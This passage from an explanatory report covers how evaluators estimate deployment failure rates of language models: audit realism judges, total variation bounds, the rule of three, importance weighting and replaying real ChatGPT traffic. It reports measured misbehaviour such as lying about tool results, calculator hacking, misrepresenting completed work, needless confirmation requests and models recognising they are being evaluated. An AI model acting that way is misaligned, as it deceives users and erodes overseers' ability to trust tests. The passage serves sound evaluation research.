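Ahlqvist and colleagues also warn that nobody has validated the models' realism judgments against human ones, and they found some of the judgments inconsistent, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These problems weaken any claim that the refined audits are realistic, but not the lower bounds on TV. The researchers know which transcript in each pair is real, so they can count the judge's correct answers, and a poor judge only makes the bound lower than it could be.

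A win rate above 50 per cent can be misleading, because the rate would be 50 per cent if audits and real transcripts had the same distribution. In a separate experiment with a different auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the audit as more realistic in 66 per cent of pairs before refinement and 83 per cent after it. A discriminator that reverses Haiku's choices is right equally often, so TV is at least 0.18 before refinement and 0.42 after. By this test, the refined audits were easier to tell from real transcripts than the original ones.

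Subject matter explains some of the distance, because many of the audits stage high-stakes situations, while most real conversations are mundane. To remove this difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the session it came from. Refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points. Running the target inside the real coding software, instead of a simulated version, raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four models. For Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, even the better of the two methods left the win rate below 20 per cent.

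So these two judges were still right in more than 80 per cent of pairs. Because each pair shared a task, the formula puts the average distance for a given task above 0.37, or above about 0.14 after allowing for the small number of sessions. The UK institute's judges had done little better than chance on a similar comparison. They were older models, which may explain the difference, but the environments and tasks also differed.

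Refinement also changed how the models behaved. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two other models rate how concerning the target's behaviour was, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a subset of 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's average rose from 0.23 to 0.35. For an unchanged system, the average of such a score can't differ between two input distributions by more than their TV distance, so the refined audits were at least about 0.12 from the originals, ignoring sampling error. GPT-5.5's average fell. The rating for how closely its audits kept to the behaviour they were supposed to test also dropped, from 0.88 to 0.73. But its average fell even in scenarios where the audits stayed on target, apparently because the original audits had put it under a kind of pressure that the refined ones did not.

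## Evaluating on deployment traffic instead of bounding the distance

An evaluator who measures the distance between test prompts and real ones usually wants to know the failure rate in deployment. With a sample of real prompts, the evaluator can estimate that rate without using the test distribution.

### One average instead of a maximum

The direct method is to draw m prompts from Q, run the system on each and grade the replies. The observed failure rate is an average of m numbers, each 0 or 1, so its error shrinks like 1/√m. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,000 prompts are enough to estimate the true rate to within 2.2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of prompt length. Estimating TV from samples would take on the order of 10^72 prompts if each were 100 tokens long.

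An evaluator can estimate a failure rate by running the system on a sample of users' prompts and counting the failures. TV is harder to estimate because it can depend on a secret list of prompts that no sample reveals. For example, if testers and users drew from two secret halves of the same set of prompts, a sample of users' prompts would still give an accurate estimate of the failure rate for users, even though it wouldn't reveal the halves.

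Rare failures are still hard to measure. The typical relative error of an estimated rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures found, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means grading ten million replies. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 cases of self-harm content per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. That corresponds to about 26 cases in a sample of 700,000, so chance alone makes the measured rate uncertain by about 20 per cent.

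### The rule of three

Often the sample contains no failures at all. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in m independent trials is (1 − p)^m. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

m × ln(1 − p) = −ln 20

p ≈ ln 20/m ≈ 3/m

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and that ln 20 is about 2.996, and the result is called the rule of three. A suite of 4,000 prompts with no failures shows only that the failure rate on such prompts is below 75 in 100,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 replies without a failure.

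A system that only just meets that standard would almost always fail the test, because at a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 the chance of 300,000 clean replies is 5 per cent. At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance is still only 74 per cent. For the bound to hold for 20 kinds of failure at once, the evaluator has to replace ln 20 with ln 400, which doubles the number of replies needed.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the rule in reverse. A failure with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. But one appearance may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind if it appeared at least ten times. To allow for up to ten new kinds, they needed an expected count of about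 20 for each, which is a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 over 700,000 replies.

These calculations assume independent trials and correct grading. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000 would double the measured rate, and grading more replies would not correct this.

### Reweighting the test results

Sometimes the evaluator can't run the system on real prompts. The logs may be private apart from their topic counts, or grading may require expert answers that exist only for the test prompts. In that case, the evaluator can reweight the test results. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

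deployment failure rate = Σ Q(x) r(x) = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x)) × r(x)

where r(x) is again the probability of failure on input x. So the deployment rate is an average over test prompts in which each failure counts Q(x)/P(x) times. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits this method, importance weighting, to Shimodaira (2000).

Take the four-type example with a suite of 4,000 prompts and the failure rates used earlier.

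| Prompt type | Test prompts | Failures | Weight Q/P | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question | 1,800 | 18 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Coding request | 1,200 | 24 | 0.83 | 20 |
| Writing and editing | 800 | 48 | 2 | 96 |
| Personal advice | 200 | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The unweighted failure rate is 110/4,000, or 2.75 per cent. The weighted rate is 220/4,000, or 5.5 per cent, which equals the true deployment rate. The TV bound for the same data was 42.75 per cent.

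Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because almost half of the weighted total comes from 20 failures on 200 prompts. If the suite is a random sample from P, the reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.66 percentage points. Grading about 1,200 real prompts would give the same precision.

The loss grows with the average squared weight, which equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence of Q from P. That average is 2.3 here, but it is about 730 million for the 500 coins with heads probability 0.6 in testing and 0.5 in use, so a weighted average of 4,000 results would be useless. Unlike direct sampling, reweighting therefore works poorly in high dimension, so evaluators have to base the weights on a few features.

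Reweighting also fails if P misses a region. Suppose the suite again has exam questions in place of personal advice. No weight can make up for the missing advice prompts, so the weighted failure rate is 3 per cent, which counts only the other three types. The true rate is 5.5 per cent. If the chatbot failed on every request for advice, the true rate would be 28 per cent, but the test results would be the same.

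The average weight can reveal that the tests miss part of real use. It should be 1, but here it is 0.75 because a quarter of real use is missing. Many evaluators self-normalise the weights, dividing by their total instead of the number of prompts. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) does this for its deployment-weighted scores and requires the tests to cover every kind of prompt found in deployment. Here, where that condition fails, self-normalising raises the estimate from 3 to 4 per cent and hides the shortfall in the weights.

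A less visible error comes from features that the weights leave out. Suppose users' requests for advice are longer and more distressed than the suite's, and the chatbot fails on 30 per cent of them instead of 10. The deployment failure rate is then 10.5 per cent, but the reweighted estimate is still 5.5. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, note that this problem is almost unavoidable with text, because any numerical representation of a prompt loses information and some causes, such as who wrote it, may not be in the text.

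They start from a doubly robust estimate, which adds a model g that predicts the probability of failure from the known features:

estimate = average of g over deployment prompts + average over test prompts of weight × (observed failure − g)

This estimate is correct on average if either the weights or g is correct, but omitted features can make both wrong. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting bias by a product of five factors. The data determine two of them, the prediction error of g and the size of the weights. The other three describe how strongly the omitted features affect failures and the weights, and how closely those two effects are related. The evaluator has to choose values for these three, perhaps by checking how much the estimate would change if a known feature were left out. The result is a worst case under stated assumptions, which seems to reflect the uncertainty better than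 a single reweighted number.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with logs can avoid reweighting by running the new model on real prompts before release. OpenAI published its version of this method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams and colleagues take a random user message from a recent conversation with an older model, keep everything up to and including that message (the prefix), and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and the same graders measure the real rate after release.

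The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its 20 categories ranged from hateful content to lying about tool results. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before its release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

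For a release decision, whether a rate rises or falls may matter most. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among comparable categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54 per cent).

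Only four of those 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 study, in which the outcomes were hidden. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two right. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses across all 13 cases have the same cause. The test for extremist content found no unsafe replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change at each release, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

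The size of the forecasts was also informative. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of a category and a release, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

### Where the forecasts did no better

A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not significantly improve on this assumption. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

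| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, while assuming no change would have been badly wrong. It predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate more than tripled, which produced the 21-fold error described earlier. This category accounts for much of the simulation's poor average score, but even without it the simulation would have done slightly worse than assuming no change.

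Williams and colleagues note that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is a fair explanation, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

The simulation gave better estimates than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

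### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the prefixes differ from the new model's real traffic, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues' second run of GPT-5.4, on prefixes from its own deployment, separates the two. For each category,

forecast/measured rate = (rate on old prefixes/rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes/measured rate)

The first ratio compares two replays that differ only in their prefixes, so it isolates the effect of the shift in traffic. The second compares a replay with the real product on the same kind of traffic, so it isolates the effect of the replay environment. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

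The largest errors came mainly from the environment, probably because the software that generated the replies differed from the product's. Calculator hacking also depends on the browser tool, so a small mismatch in how the replay handled tools could plausibly remove most cases of it.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another language model supplied the tools' responses. When this model was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent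 without these resources.

Later releases suggest a way to reduce the environment's effect. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's measured rates. If the replay distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the factor cancels. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 would misrepresent completed work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. The median environment error was still 1.5-fold. OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much.

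### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than traditional tests do. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write the replies in all three settings, and used separate copies of it to classify whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The share classified as evaluations was 5.38 per cent for real conversations, 5.12 per cent for replayed ones and at least 98.9 per cent for every group of traditional tests. Since the same model wrote all the replies, these rates imply a TV of about 0.93 or more between each of those groups and real traffic. The nearly equal rates for replayed and real conversations don't prove that the distance between those two is small.

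The match is less close in newer work with agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. That is reassuring, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

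### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 of the public WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time. This is better than one might expect from data two to three years old.

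Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat on a slightly larger set of models, and 95 per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although its conversations took place before that behaviour existed.

Errors were on average about 37 times larger in six categories of behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than in the other categories. A few behaviours that hardly appeared in the replays probably dominate that average, but it makes sense that errors were larger in these categories, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3 per cent contain only a greeting.

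Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which shows whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### What replay leaves open

Traffic keeps changing after a release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though system prompt changes may explain some of this. They sampled prefixes from a long period and now think that using only the latest traffic might have been better.

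Users also change what they write in response to the new model. A replayed prefix contains messages people wrote to its predecessor, so it can't include requests that only the new model's abilities would prompt. Attackers probably adapt the most, because they look for the new model's weaknesses once they can use it, while old logs contain the attacks they tried on its predecessor.

Replaying deployment traffic mostly misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays.

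Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky prefixes more heavily and then correcting for it, which is reweighting with weights that the evaluator controls. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and a filter selects 1 per cent of traffic that contains 90 per cent of the failures. A uniform sample of 300,000 replies would contain about 3 failures. If half the sample came from the filtered traffic, it would contain about 135, each with a weight of 1/50. But this helps only with the failures that the filter catches. By the rule of three, 150,000 replies with no failures from the remaining traffic would show only that the rate there is below 2 in 100,000, which is twice the overall rate.

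Access to data limits who can evaluate models on deployment traffic. Even OpenAI's sample left out business customers, software that uses its models through the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let their data be used to improve models. Outsiders can replay WildChat with any company's model, and Sheahan and Carroll did so with 15 models from four companies. But they could compare the forecasts with real failure rates only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether the forecast errors would be similar for the other companies' models.
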